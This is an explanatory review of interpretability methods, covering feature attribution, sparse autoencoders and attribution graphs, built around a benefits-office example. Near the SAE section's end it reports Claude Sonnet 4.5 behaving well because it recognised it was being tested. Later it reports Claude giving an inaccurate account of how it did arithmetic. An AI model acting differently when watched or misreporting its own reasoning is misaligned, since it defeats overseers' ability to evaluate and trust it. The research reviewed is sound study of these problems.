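The two-rule example is artificial, but Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a much more general result in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. Their result applies to every method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline. It is linear if, when a model only adds up separate effects of its features, each feature's score depends only on that feature's own effect.

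The theorem concerns what a user can infer from a score about the model's behaviour near the actual input. Suppose a claimant has an income of €1,000 and the baseline income is zero. One model's refusal score rises steadily from 0.2 at the baseline to 0.8 at €1,000 and keeps rising. Another model's score rises from 0.2 to a peak at €900, then falls, passing 0.8 at €1,000. If income is the only feature, completeness requires an attribution score of 0.6 for income in both models. Yet a slightly higher income would make refusal more likely in the first model and less likely in the second.

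Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any combination of score and behaviour near the input, there is a model that has both. Their proof assumes that the feature can vary around its current value and that the baseline includes values further away. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any local behaviour with straight-line pieces elsewhere, which is true of neural networks of moderate size. The proof uses continuous features, but they say it extends to features with more than a few separate values.

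Therefore, no procedure for turning the scores into a yes-or-no verdict is guaranteed to beat guessing. For any such procedure, the guaranteed rates of correct "yes" and correct "no" verdicts add up to at most 1, and a coin toss also reaches 1.

This is a worst-case result, and the scores might be more reliable for trained networks than for the ones in the proof. To test this, the researchers trained ten small networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10 percent of its range and checked whether the scores predicted which way the output would change and which features it was sensitive to. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tables, but not on the images.

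Some scores are still reliable despite the theorem. Most methods are right on a linear model, and plain gradients are reliable for sufficiently small changes. But *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that individual scores can fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features. It also proves that scoring such features as a group can work, which is a reason to score the whole statement about March instead of its separate words.

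### Different methods, different answers

Even in a simple case, two methods based on reasonable axioms can give different results. Suppose a benefit pays the rent or a cap, whichever is lower, and a claimant with a rent of €100 faces a cap of €300. If both inputs start from zero, integrated gradients attribute the whole payment to the rent, because the rent stays below the cap as both rise in proportion to their actual values. Shapley values attribute €50 to each. Sundararajan and colleagues, who use the same function as an example, admit that preferring one result is "somewhat subjective".

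Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often seen explanation methods disagree. One had seen a loan refusal where one method scored a bankruptcy as counting towards the refusal and another scored it as counting against. The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients. When they listed each method's 11 highest-scoring words for a network that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs of methods had fewer than one in ten of these words in the same position.

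That measure is strict, because two lists with the same words shifted by one place would score zero. Agreement was also much better in some settings. For example, LIME and SHAP ranked regions of images very similarly, with a correlation of 0.90. More worryingly, when the researchers asked practitioners how they resolve disagreements, in 86 percent of the answers they described arbitrary rules, such as choosing a favourite method, or admitted they didn't know.

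Sarpong and Commey argue that it usually makes no sense to ask which of two methods is correct, because what each one measures depends on its baseline and other assumptions. They want researchers to report those assumptions with the scores. This would make the scores easier to interpret, but it would also give a benefits office a choice of baseline, and an office that could choose after seeing the results could often get the explanation it wanted.

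### Tests on language models in 2026

Most of this evidence comes from small or older networks. Two studies from 2026 tested attribution on language models with up to 70 billion parameters, and both found that earlier tests had been misleading.

*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) examines a test of attribution methods that keeps each token with a probability equal to its attribution score and blanks out the rest. A method gets a good mark if the output hardly changes. But a method that gives high scores to everything keeps more of the text, which can raise its mark. On film reviews, random scores kept 80 tokens on average and got a mark of 0.132, while integrated gradients kept 18 and got 0.089.

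Their correction raises every score $s_i$ to the same power $\alpha$, chosen so that the average equals a fixed share $\pi$ of the $m$ tokens:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

If two tokens have scores of 0.25 and 0.81, raising the scores to the power of ½ gives 0.5 and 0.9, so the test keeps 70 percent of the text on average. Huang and Chan repeated the test, keeping between 5 and 95 percent of the text, on three tasks with fixed answers and two that involved writing text.

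With the correction, all eight methods slightly beat random scores on average when the test kept the high-scoring tokens. On one of the two smaller models, their averages ranged from 0.46 to 0.51, against 0.43 for random scores. When the test removed the high-scoring tokens instead, three of the eight did worse than random on that model. Huang and Chan's new method did best in this second test, but they had chosen one of its settings separately for each model and dataset using the same measures.

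For the most part, the methods beat random scores only when more than half of the words stayed in the text. Huang and Chan do not know whether this is because the models need context or because the methods put the top words in the wrong order. Either explanation is a problem for an office that wants to name the five words that mattered most.

In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) compared the words that an explanation method selects with random selections of the same size. They tested seven models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on four English tasks, with 500 examples per dataset. They kept the top 20 percent of tokens in each example and measured how much of the prediction those tokens preserved. In their illustration, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a 0.78 probability of being positive, an empty text gets 0.50, and "gorgeous" and "seductive" alone get 0.72. The two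 words preserve (0.72 − 0.50)/(0.78 − 0.50), or 79 percent, of the signal. If they preserve more than 46 of 50 random selections do, the win rate is 92 percent.

They scored tokens in two ways, by gradients and by the model's attention weights. When they deleted the remaining tokens, 18 of the 56 combinations of model, task and method had a win rate below 50 percent. Some were just below, at 49.6 percent for example, but others were far lower. In several film reviews the gradient method gave its top score to the word "a" and lost to every random selection.

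The results also depended on what replaced the missing words. For one Llama model judging whether one sentence follows from another, attention had a win rate of 86 percent when the researchers deleted the unselected tokens. The win rate fell to 43 percent when they filled the gaps with words from other examples. For a Qwen model on the same task, the win rate was about 77 percent with both methods, which is much better evidence that the selected words mattered.

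Basu and Chakraborty also checked whether faithful explanations resemble human ones. The dataset for the sentence task includes the words that people marked as reasons for the answer. In three models, the overlap between these words and the selected ones had almost no correlation with the win rate (at most 0.033 in absolute value). The test covered only one dataset and three fairly small models, and measurement noise would also pull a correlation towards zero. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that an explanation is more likely to be faithful because it highlights the words a caseworker would have chosen.

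### Where attribution still helps

Attribution is most useful for deciding what to test next. Multiplying gradients by inputs is fast. In Huang and Chan's timings on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it took 0.63 seconds per film review, compared with 45 seconds for a method that blanks out the tokens one after another. An engineer can use the scores to find suspicious passages in thousands of files, then change those passages and run the model again. If the address scores highly in many refused claims, the engineer has a good reason to investigate, although the scores alone do not prove that the address caused the refusals.

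For a narrow question, the office can skip the scores and test the model directly. Bilodeau and colleagues show that repeated runs can reliably detect whether a model is sensitive to a feature, as long as the model's output cannot change too abruptly. In their example with ten features, detecting a small effect more than 90 percent of the time took roughly 20,000 runs. But an office that only wants to know about the March record and the address needs just the four test files described earlier, or a few more to try several addresses.

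Researchers also apply attribution to features inside the network and, with attribution graphs, to whole chains of features. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP scores for 116 internal features with the effects of changing those features. The scores correlated modestly with the size of the effects (about 0.26) and almost not at all with their direction. An analyst could use the scores to find features that matter to a refusal, but would have to change a feature to learn whether it made refusal more or less likely.

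## Concepts found inside the model

Researchers must find a network's features before analysts can score or change them. They usually do this with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained on the activations of the first. The SAE rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, and researchers hope that each direction stands for one concept.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

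An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes an activation $h$ and computes a strength $z_j$ for every feature $j$ in the dictionary:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}})$$

ReLU is the function that turns negative numbers into zero, so a feature is either absent or present with a positive strength. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction $d_j$ by its strength and adds up the results:

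$$\hat{h} = \sum_j z_j\, d_j + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The table $W_{\text{enc}}$, the directions and the two constants $b$ are parameters. Training adjusts them to make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over many activations:

$$L = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j z_j$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and the SAE's copy of it. The second is a sparsity penalty, weighted by $\lambda$. Without the penalty, the SAE could use thousands of features at once, and the list would be as hard to read as the activation itself. Researchers usually fix the length of every direction at 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking all the strengths and lengthening the directions to compensate.

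Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) learn large dictionaries of features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with 73,728 features on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model with 2,304 numbers in each activation. In their main comparison, about 160 features were active at a time.

The penalty also makes training favour strengths that are slightly too low. Suppose an activation is the point (1, 1), the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and $\lambda$ is 0.1. Strengths of 1 and 1 reproduce the point exactly, with a loss of 0.2. Strengths of 0.95 and 0.95 leave a small error but reduce the loss to 0.195. Newer types of SAE limit the number of active features more directly. TopK keeps a fixed number of the highest-scoring features and sets the rest to zero, BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of activations, and JumpReLU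 learns a threshold for each feature.

### Different dictionaries, different concepts

The point (1, 1) is the sum of (1, 0) and (0, 1), but it is also about 1.41 times a single diagonal direction, (0.71, 0.71). Suppose that in the benefit claim the first number stands for the missing March record and the second for an address in a particular district. An analyst using the first dictionary would report two concepts, while an analyst using the diagonal would report only one, a missing record in that district.

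The reconstruction error is zero for both descriptions, so the features are not identifiable from reconstruction alone. The sparsity penalty favours the diagonal, because 1.41 is less than 1 + 1. That makes the diagonal a shorter description, but the later layers of the model may still respond to the record and the address separately.

If a dictionary has room for all three directions, the penalty for a file with both properties is lowest when only the diagonal is used. The "missing record" feature then stays at zero even though the record is missing. This problem is called absorption. Barez and colleagues give the example of a feature for words starting with S that is inactive on "short" because a more specific feature for that word is active instead. An analyst who searched the refused claims for the "missing record" feature could overlook exactly the ones from that district.

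Features can also split as the dictionary grows. A feature for "bank" may split into one for investment banks and one for river banks, which is an improvement, or into several that detect only the word. The number of concepts an analyst finds therefore depends partly on the size of the dictionary.

### How a feature gets its label

Training doesn't name the directions it produces, so Korznikov and colleagues used a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to name features. They gave it up to 15 passages in which a feature was strongest and asked it to describe what the passages had in common. One description was "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals". They then gave a second copy of the model the description and 100 passages, half of which activated the feature, and asked it to guess which ones did. The share of correct guesses is the feature's interpretability score.

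A poor label can still get a high score. Suppose the second model correctly classifies 90 percent of the active passages and 90 percent of the inactive ones, and the feature is active in one passage out of 1,000. In a collection of 100,000 passages, the label would pick out 90 of the 100 active ones, but also 9,990 inactive ones. Fewer than one in 100 of the passages it picked out would activate the feature. The score doesn't reflect this problem because half of the passages in the test are active.

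The label also describes only the texts that activate a feature, not what the network does with it. A feature labelled "missing documents" may therefore be active on a refused claim without having contributed to the refusal.

### Known features and random features

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to compare with an SAE's dictionary. Korznikov and colleagues therefore made artificial activations from features they had chosen. They drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and made each activation by adding about 20 of them at varying strengths. They then trained four types of SAE, giving each the correct dictionary size and number of active features, which nobody knows for a real model.

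In the more realistic version of the test, some features were much more common than others. All four types of SAE explained about 71 percent of the variance in the activations (always guessing the average would explain none). But three of them, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and a type with nested dictionaries called Matryoshka, recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features, almost all of them common ones. With 3,200 directions in only 100 dimensions, many different combinations of directions add up to nearly the same point, so an SAE can reconstruct the activations well with the wrong features.

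TopK was the exception, recovering 43 percent of the features in this version and 99.9 percent in a simpler one where all features were equally common. BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200 in the simpler version. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit leaves less room for alternative solutions. But they found no such advantage on real activations, and they attribute TopK's success to the artificial setting. The setting may also be too hard in one respect, because its feature directions were random. A trained network can arrange its features to reduce interference, as the small networks studied by Elhage and colleagues did.

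Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs trained on real models with three versions in which one part was random and could change little or not at all. In the first, the feature directions stayed random. In the second, they could turn by at most about 37 degrees from a random start. In the third, the encoder's directions stayed random, so chance largely determined which texts activated each feature. If the usual tests detect real features, an ordinary SAE should easily beat all three.

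The ordinary SAE often scored only slightly higher than the partly random versions. The best partly random version scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the ordinary SAE. On probing, which tests whether a single feature can identify a concept such as a profession or a language, the scores were 0.69 and 0.72 respectively, where guessing gives 0.50. With tens of thousands of features in a dictionary, some will match almost any concept by chance.

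In the last test, on editing facts, the researchers replaced some of the feature strengths for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" and checked whether the model then placed Paris in Japan but still said its people speak French. The best partly random version scored 0.73 and the ordinary SAE scored 0.72.

The best partly random version was not the same one on every test, as the results for BatchTopK show:

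| Test | Ordinary SAE | Directions can turn a little | Random directions | Random encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Probing with one feature | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Editing facts | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The version that matched the ordinary SAE on editing was also the least random. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that its directions have practically no chance of closely matching an arbitrary true feature (a cosine of 0.8 or more). But the directions can match one partially, so this version could still learn a good deal. In 2,304 dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any given feature, with a typical cosine of about 0.02. Turning it 37 degrees towards the feature raises the cosine to 0.6. With fully random directions, the editing score fell to 0.55.

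The ordinary SAEs did significantly better in 41 of 60 comparisons on probing and editing, across two models and three layers. Training does improve the features, but by so little on these tests that a good score is weak evidence that the model uses a feature. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict against SAEs.

### Training the same SAE again

Training starts from random parameters, and a different starting point can produce a different dictionary. According to Barez and colleagues, often fewer than half of the features recur when researchers repeat the training with different random choices. Common features with a clear meaning tend to recur, while rare or context-specific ones vary much more.

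More training data helps, but the usual scores hardly show it, because two SAEs can score nearly the same and have mostly different features. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. Even with little data, the SAEs came close to the reference on reconstruction and probing. But when the researchers paired each SAE's features one to one with those of the reference, only 2 percent matched closely for one SAE trained on 5 million tokens, and 29 percent for the same type trained on 50 million.

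The differences may be less important than they appear from these figures. Ghosh and colleagues cite earlier research in which the unstable features contributed little to reconstruction and formed groups. The individual directions in a group changed between runs, but the group covered the same part of activation space each time, just as different pairs of axes can describe the same flat surface. An analyst could then rely on the group, but a letter to the claimant that named a single feature might have to name a different one after another training run.

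### Rewording the same text

Rewording a text without changing its meaning can also change which features are active. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this on models from five families. They replaced one word with a synonym, replaced all the content words before a chosen point, or had a language model rephrase the sentence. They then listed the 20 most active features before and after each change, and divided the number of features on both lists by the number on at least one list.

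When one word was replaced with a synonym, the average overlap across layers ranged from 0.37 for GPT-2 to 0.78 for Gemma 2 2B. After a full rephrasing, it ranged from 0.13 to 0.54. Two lists of 20 features share 14 at an overlap of 0.54, and four or five at 0.13. These figures show how far the overlap can fall, and a typical rewording may reduce it less.

Part of the change may come from the language model itself. Ladner and Althoff point out that replacing one word with a synonym changed the model's next-token prediction in 21 percent of cases. An SAE that showed the same features in those cases could miss a real difference in the model's processing.

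They also tried to fix this by retraining an SAE for GPT-2 to stay accurate on every input in a region around each sentence. This lowered the guaranteed upper limit on its reconstruction error by about 90 percent. But they could prove for only two or three of the 20 leading features that no rewording in the region would remove them. They attribute this mainly to the fragility of GPT-2. If they are right, a better SAE would not make the explanation stable. A claimant could reasonably object to a model that processes her file differently depending on which synonym she used.

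The SAE can also add instability. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, studied TopK SAEs, where a feature is active only if its score is among the $k$ highest. If $k$ is 3 and the scores are 5.0, 3.1, 2.02 and 2.01, a tiny change can swap the last two features and put a different concept on the list. In GPT-2, features close to the cutoff disappeared after 94.1 percent of paraphrases, compared with 0.6 percent for those furthest above it.

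Rare features, those active in 0.5 to 5 percent of cases, were affected most. When Huang and colleagues raised $k$ from 32 to 128, the share of rare features that stayed active after a paraphrase fell from 64.5 to 49.7 percent, although reconstruction improved. A higher $k$ moves the cutoff into a range where many features have almost the same score. Training the SAE to keep the scores of active features above those of the closest inactive ones after a paraphrase raised the share by 8.83 percentage points. Some rare features may track particular words and should disappear when those words change, but a feature for a missing income record should stay active if a paraphrase of the file uses "payslip" instead.

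### Whether the benchmarks are reliable

The tests of interpretability, probing and editing belong to SAEBench, the standard collection of benchmarks for SAEs. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) checked whether six SAEBench measures gave the same SAE the same score when run again, whether scores rose during training, and, where possible, whether they agreed with the truth on artificial data.

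Two measures of the quality of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) failed. Both switch off features associated with a concept and check whether only that concept is affected. With 500 features switched off, both gave lower scores the longer an SAE had trained, as if an untrained SAE were better. Chanin recommends against using either measure to evaluate SAEs.

The other measures were noisier than researchers had assumed. Chanin scored one SAE repeatedly and calculated that two single scores must differ by at least 0.016 for interpretability, or 0.035 for probing with one feature, before the difference is reliable. By this standard, the gap of 0.03 that Korznikov and colleagues found is probably real for interpretability but could be noise for probing. In their own statistical test, probing scores did not differ significantly between the ordinary BatchTopK SAE and the one with random directions.

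Similar SAEs are even harder to rank. Chanin trained four variants of one type three times each, and on several measures a different variant scored best in each round. The most reliable measure was a version of probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five, but even it separated the variants poorly. A near tie between an ordinary and a partly random SAE can therefore mean that the features are poor or that the test is too imprecise to detect a difference. In either case, an office has little basis for citing a feature's good score as proof that its explanation is faithful.

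### What SAEs are good for

Interventions provide better evidence than labels do. In the Paris test, changing the features changed the model's answer, which would not happen if the network did not use those directions. This does not prove that each direction represents a single concept in the network, since partly random directions worked too. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend also testing each feature for necessity, sufficiency and specificity.

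Some researchers also value SAEs for removing an unwanted influence. Marks, who worked on one such method, describes a system that relied on gender when classifying people's biographies. His team found the features related to gender and removed their influence, without needing a dataset labelled by gender. A benefits office could try the same with the claimant's address. But Marks acknowledges that deleting gendered words from the biographies also worked well, so the task was easier than it had seemed.

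The best-known negative results come from Google DeepMind, where Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect harmful requests to a language model. In work reported in March 2025, they compared linear probes, which read the whole activation, with classifiers that read only one or a few SAE features. They expected the SAE classifiers to do better on unfamiliar requests, because a classifier with fewer inputs is less likely to pick up accidental patterns. Instead, SAE classifiers with five or more features were nearly perfect on familiar data but did worse on unfamiliar data, where the linear probes remained nearly perfect. The team decided to give basic research on SAEs a lower priority.

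Marks objected that this test reveals little about SAEs themselves. He argued that even an SAE that split activations perfectly into human concepts might not beat a linear probe, because a classifier based on a few sensible concepts won't necessarily generalise better. The objection is reasonable, since a probe learns from labelled examples of exactly what the researchers want to detect, while an SAE has to find its concepts without labels. But it also implies that someone who knows what to look for may not need an SAE.

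The DeepMind team did have one success with SAEs, which helped them notice accidental formatting differences between their harmful and harmless examples. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simpler methods could also detect accidental patterns and poor data, but did not rule out that SAEs are useful for other tasks. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they describe being repeatedly misled by promising results that disappeared once they found a strong method to compare SAEs with.

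By the end of 2025, the DeepMind team had settled on a narrower role for SAEs. Its essay *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* calls them "a powerful tool for unsupervised discovery", meaning they help find things nobody has thought to look for. The essay credits SAEs with helping to show that models represent whether they can recall facts about a person or thing, and with uncovering a goal that researchers had hidden in a model. When researchers already know what they are looking for, it recommends building a dataset and using simpler methods.

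One of its examples is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which recognised when Anthropic was testing it and behaved well for that reason. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with this awareness from the model's activations, the measured rate of bad behaviour rose from zero to about 8 percent. Directions from SAEs did no better than this simple one.

In the benefits office, an SAE would be most useful if nobody already suspected that the address affected decisions. An engineer could look for features that are active more often in refused claims than in paid ones, and find one that responds most strongly to passages mentioning streets in the same district. The feature might be an artefact of the dictionary, and its label might be wrong, but she could test the suspicion without relying on either. As with a high attribution score, she could change the address in a sample of files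 and see whether the decisions changed.

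## Tracing the computation step by step

A list of the features that were active when a model recommended refusal does not show which of them led to the recommendation. To find out, researchers trace the computation from input to output and test its steps. Some intervene on parts of the model itself, while others build a more readable substitute and trace the computation there.

### Activation patching

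In activation patching, an analyst runs the model on two inputs, copies part of its internal state from one run into the other, and measures how the output changes. Suppose two versions of the claimant's file differ in one word, "no income record for March" and "an income record for March", and the score for "refuse" is 3 points above the score for "pay" in the first version and 1 point below it in the second. The analyst reruns the first version with the activation at the word "March" in layer 20 replaced by the one from the second version, and lets the later layers compute as usual. If the gap between the scores drops from 3 to 0, this one activation accounts for three quarters of the difference between the two files. Repeating the test at other layers and positions shows where the information about March travels.

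The choice of the second input limits what the analyst can find. Both versions contain the same address, so copying activations between them cannot show whether the address also contributed to the refusal. To test that, the analyst would need another pair of files with different addresses.

Barez and colleagues describe several refinements. Path patching changes only what one part of the network sends to one other part. A program called ACDC automates this by starting at the output, working backwards and cutting every connection whose effect is below a threshold, until only a circuit remains. It needs a separate run for each connection. A faster method estimates the effects of all connections together, using gradients:

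$$s \approx \frac{\partial M}{\partial h}\,\bigl(h_{\text{first}} - h_{\text{second}}\bigr)$$

Here $M$ is the output score and $h$ is the value passed along a connection in each of the two runs. If the score rises by 0.5 for every unit of $h$, and $h$ is 2 units higher in the first run, the estimated effect is 1. The method takes two ordinary runs and one gradient calculation for the whole network, but its estimate is wrong wherever the gradient is misleading, such as where the output has levelled off.

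One of the best-understood circuits completes repeated sequences. Given the tokens A B C A B, many language models predict C. In a small model with two layers and no feed-forward blocks, two attention heads (units that each carry out attention separately) are enough to do this. The first copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of C also holds the information that B came before it. At the second B, the other head uses this information to locate C and raises C's score as the next token. In larger models, more components contribute to the same behaviour.

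### Replacing the feed-forward blocks

The parts in such circuits are usually whole attention heads or feed-forward blocks, each of which does many unrelated things. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), the main description of Anthropic's method, traces features instead. The method uses transcoders rather than sparse autoencoders. A transcoder learns to predict a feed-forward block's output from its input through a short list of active features, so it can take the block's place. Sparse autoencoders describe an activation but not how a block computes its output.

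Their version is a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of the feed-forward block at that layer and every later one:

$$z_k = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{k}\,x_k), \qquad \hat{m}_\ell = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{k\to\ell}\, z_k$$

In these formulas, $x_k$ is the input to the block at layer $k$, $z_k$ is the list of feature strengths at that layer, and $\hat{m}_\ell$ is the predicted output of the block at layer $\ell$. Training reduces the sum of the prediction errors at all layers and a penalty for using many features.

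Features that span layers make the trace shorter and easier to read. When Ameisen and colleagues gave a model the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", transcoders trained separately for each layer produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. A cross-layer transcoder merged these into features at the first layer, but it left out a loop in which Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthened each other. If the original model contains that loop, the shorter trace misdescribes how the model works.

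The researchers built transcoders for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024, and for an 18-layer research model. Replacing all of a model's feed-forward blocks with its transcoder gives a replacement model. The best replacement for the 18-layer model had 10 million features and predicted the same most likely token as the original on 50 percent of test prompts. The test used only cases where the original was right but less than 80 percent confident, so agreement on ordinary text could be higher. Barez and colleagues add that the evidence comes mainly from small models and short texts, with little testing on unfamiliar kinds of input.

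### From a replacement model to a graph

To explain a model's output on one prompt, the researchers build a local replacement model for that prompt. They run the original model, record its attention weights and the factors it uses to rescale activations, and hold both fixed in the replacement. They then add an error term wherever the transcoder's prediction differs from the block's real output. The local replacement then exactly reproduces every activation and output score of the original on that prompt.

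The error terms guarantee the exact match, so it is not evidence of a good explanation. If a block's real output is 5 and the transcoder predicts 3, the error term is 2. A useless transcoder that always predicted 0 would have an error term of 5 and match just as well. The match also holds only for that prompt, because the attention weights and errors are different for other text.

The attribution graph is a diagram of this local model. Its nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the error terms and the possible output tokens. An edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ has the value

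$$A_{s\to t} = z_s\, w_{s\to t}$$

where $z_s$ is the strength of the first feature and $w_{s\to t}$ is its direct effect on the second per unit of strength. A feature with strength 2 and an effect of 0.3 per unit contributes 0.6. The incoming contributions add up to the target feature's total input, which determines whether it becomes active. Fixing the attention weights is what makes this simple addition possible.

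Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers prune the graph. They ignore the signs of the edges and rescale them so that each node's inputs add up to 1. If $A$ is the table of rescaled edges, the influence of every node on every other through paths of any length is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I-A)^{-1} - I$$

If the "March" feature supplies half the input to a "missing document" feature, which supplies 40 percent of the input to "refuse", that path has an influence of 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.2. The program keeps the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output. The remaining graph typically has a tenth of the nodes and explains about 20 percent less of the behaviour.

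People choose how much of the graph to prune. The completeness score measures how much of the important nodes' input comes from something other than error terms. For one prompt about an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes scored 0.87. The default setting left 55 nodes and a score of 0.70, and stronger pruning left 27 nodes and a score of 0.58. People then label the features and group similar ones by hand, because automatic grouping did not work well enough.

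### How Claude adds 36 and 59

The clearest published example is Claude 3.5 Haiku completing the prompt "calc: 36+59=" with 95. The graph contains features for the exact numbers, their rough size and their last digits. The computation then splits into parallel paths.

On one path, features for "a number near 36" and "a number near 60" activate a feature for a sum near 92. On a second path, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for this pair of endings, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. Another path has intermediate precision. Features for the full answer appear only near the end of the network.

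The features for pairs of endings work like entries in a memorised addition table. Ameisen and colleagues show why the network needs such a step. Before the threshold, a feature's input is a weighted sum, so the contributions of the two numbers simply add up. If $f(a,b)$ is the input for the sum $a+b$, then

$$f(1,4) + f(2,3) = f(1,3) + f(2,4)$$

A feature for "the sum is 5" would need positive inputs for 1+4 and 2+3. Those two inputs add up to the same total as the inputs for 1+3 and 2+4, so at least one of the latter would also be positive, and the feature would respond to that pair too. A single step therefore cannot recognise sums in general. The network first has to recognise particular pairs and then combine the results.

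The researchers tested the graph by multiplying the strengths of selected features in the original model by −1 and recording the effect. When they reversed the features for the ending 6 in this way, Claude answered 98, as if both numbers ended in 9. Reversing the features for the ending 9 produced 91, although two numbers ending in 6 should give a sum ending in 2. Reversing the features for the pair of endings spread the model's answers over a range of about five numbers.

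An answer of 98 would also fit the method children learn at school, because 39 + 59 is 98. In that method, however, the tens digit depends on a 1 carried over from the last digits. Suppressing either last digit left the features for a sum near 92 mostly intact, and suppressing the rough sizes did not affect the last-digit path, which is evidence that the two paths are separate.

In a companion study, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude how it had arrived at 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. This method gives the right answer, but it was not the one Claude had used, because the graph for this conversation contained the same features as before and no sign of the school method. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training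 data, and learned to do arithmetic through a different process.

The researchers also found the feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 active in texts that do not look like sums. In one text, the model had to predict the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the predicted year became 1998. This is good evidence that the feature takes part in addition generally, since they had found it in a different kind of prompt.

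### How much of the computation a graph captures

Arithmetic suits this method unusually well because the researchers could plot each feature's response to all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Nobody can do that for all possible benefit claims. Even in arithmetic, the researchers mislabelled some features when they relied on sample texts alone. For example, they thought a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 was a feature for all sums ending in 5.

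Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This estimate is subjective and applies to prompts they chose. The published cases are successes, and the researchers say that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Fixing the attention weights causes some of the failures. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude a multiple-choice question about the year in which the Second World War ended, and it correctly chose B, 1945. The graph traced the answer to the letter B in the question, but did not show how the model determined that B was correct, because attention had made that connection. A benefits model may similarly use attention to compare the months the office asked for with the months the claimant documented. The graph could then connect "March" to "refuse" without showing how the model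 detected that the March record was missing.

Error terms can also hide the explanation. When a request for malicious software was disguised with odd spelling and capital letters, almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error terms, and the researchers could not trace why Claude refused. The graph also normally leaves out inactive features, which can matter to an answer. For example, familiar names switch off Claude's features for being unable to answer, and a false answer may depend on those features being inactive.

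Where the graph shows a path, its predictions are fairly good over short distances. For pairs of features, the influence calculated from the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect on the second feature when the first was removed. Ameisen and colleagues also made the same changes in the local replacement model and the original model, then compared the effects one layer later. The effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the errors grew considerably in later layers.

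The interventions are a coarser test than they seem. Lindsey and colleagues usually changed whole groups of features and chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect. They also kept the attention weights fixed, so they did not measure any effect that worked by redirecting attention. Some changes in intermediate features follow automatically from the way they intervened, so they treat changes in the model's answers as the most important evidence.

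Rewording is a problem for transcoders as well as sparse autoencoders. When Ladner and Althoff ran their paraphrase test on transcoders for four small models, the average overlap between the leading features ranged from 0.57 to 0.79 after replacing one word with a synonym and from 0.31 to 0.54 after a full rephrasing.

The absence of the address from a graph of the refused claim is weak evidence that the address had no influence. Lindsey and colleagues make the same point about safety audits, saying there is a "very significant likelihood" that their method would miss the important computation.

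### What tracing costs

A complete cross-layer transcoder is often larger than the model it explains. Let $d$ be the length of an activation, $L$ the number of layers and $e$ the number of features per layer divided by $d$. Each table of parameters that connects activations with features then has $e d^2$ entries. The transcoder needs one table per layer for reading. For writing, features at the first layer need $L$ tables, those at the second need $L-1$, and so on, which makes $L(L+1)/2$. Ignoring small terms, the total is

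$$N = e d^2\left(L + \frac{L(L+1)}{2}\right) = \frac{e d^2}{2}\,(L^2 + 3L)$$

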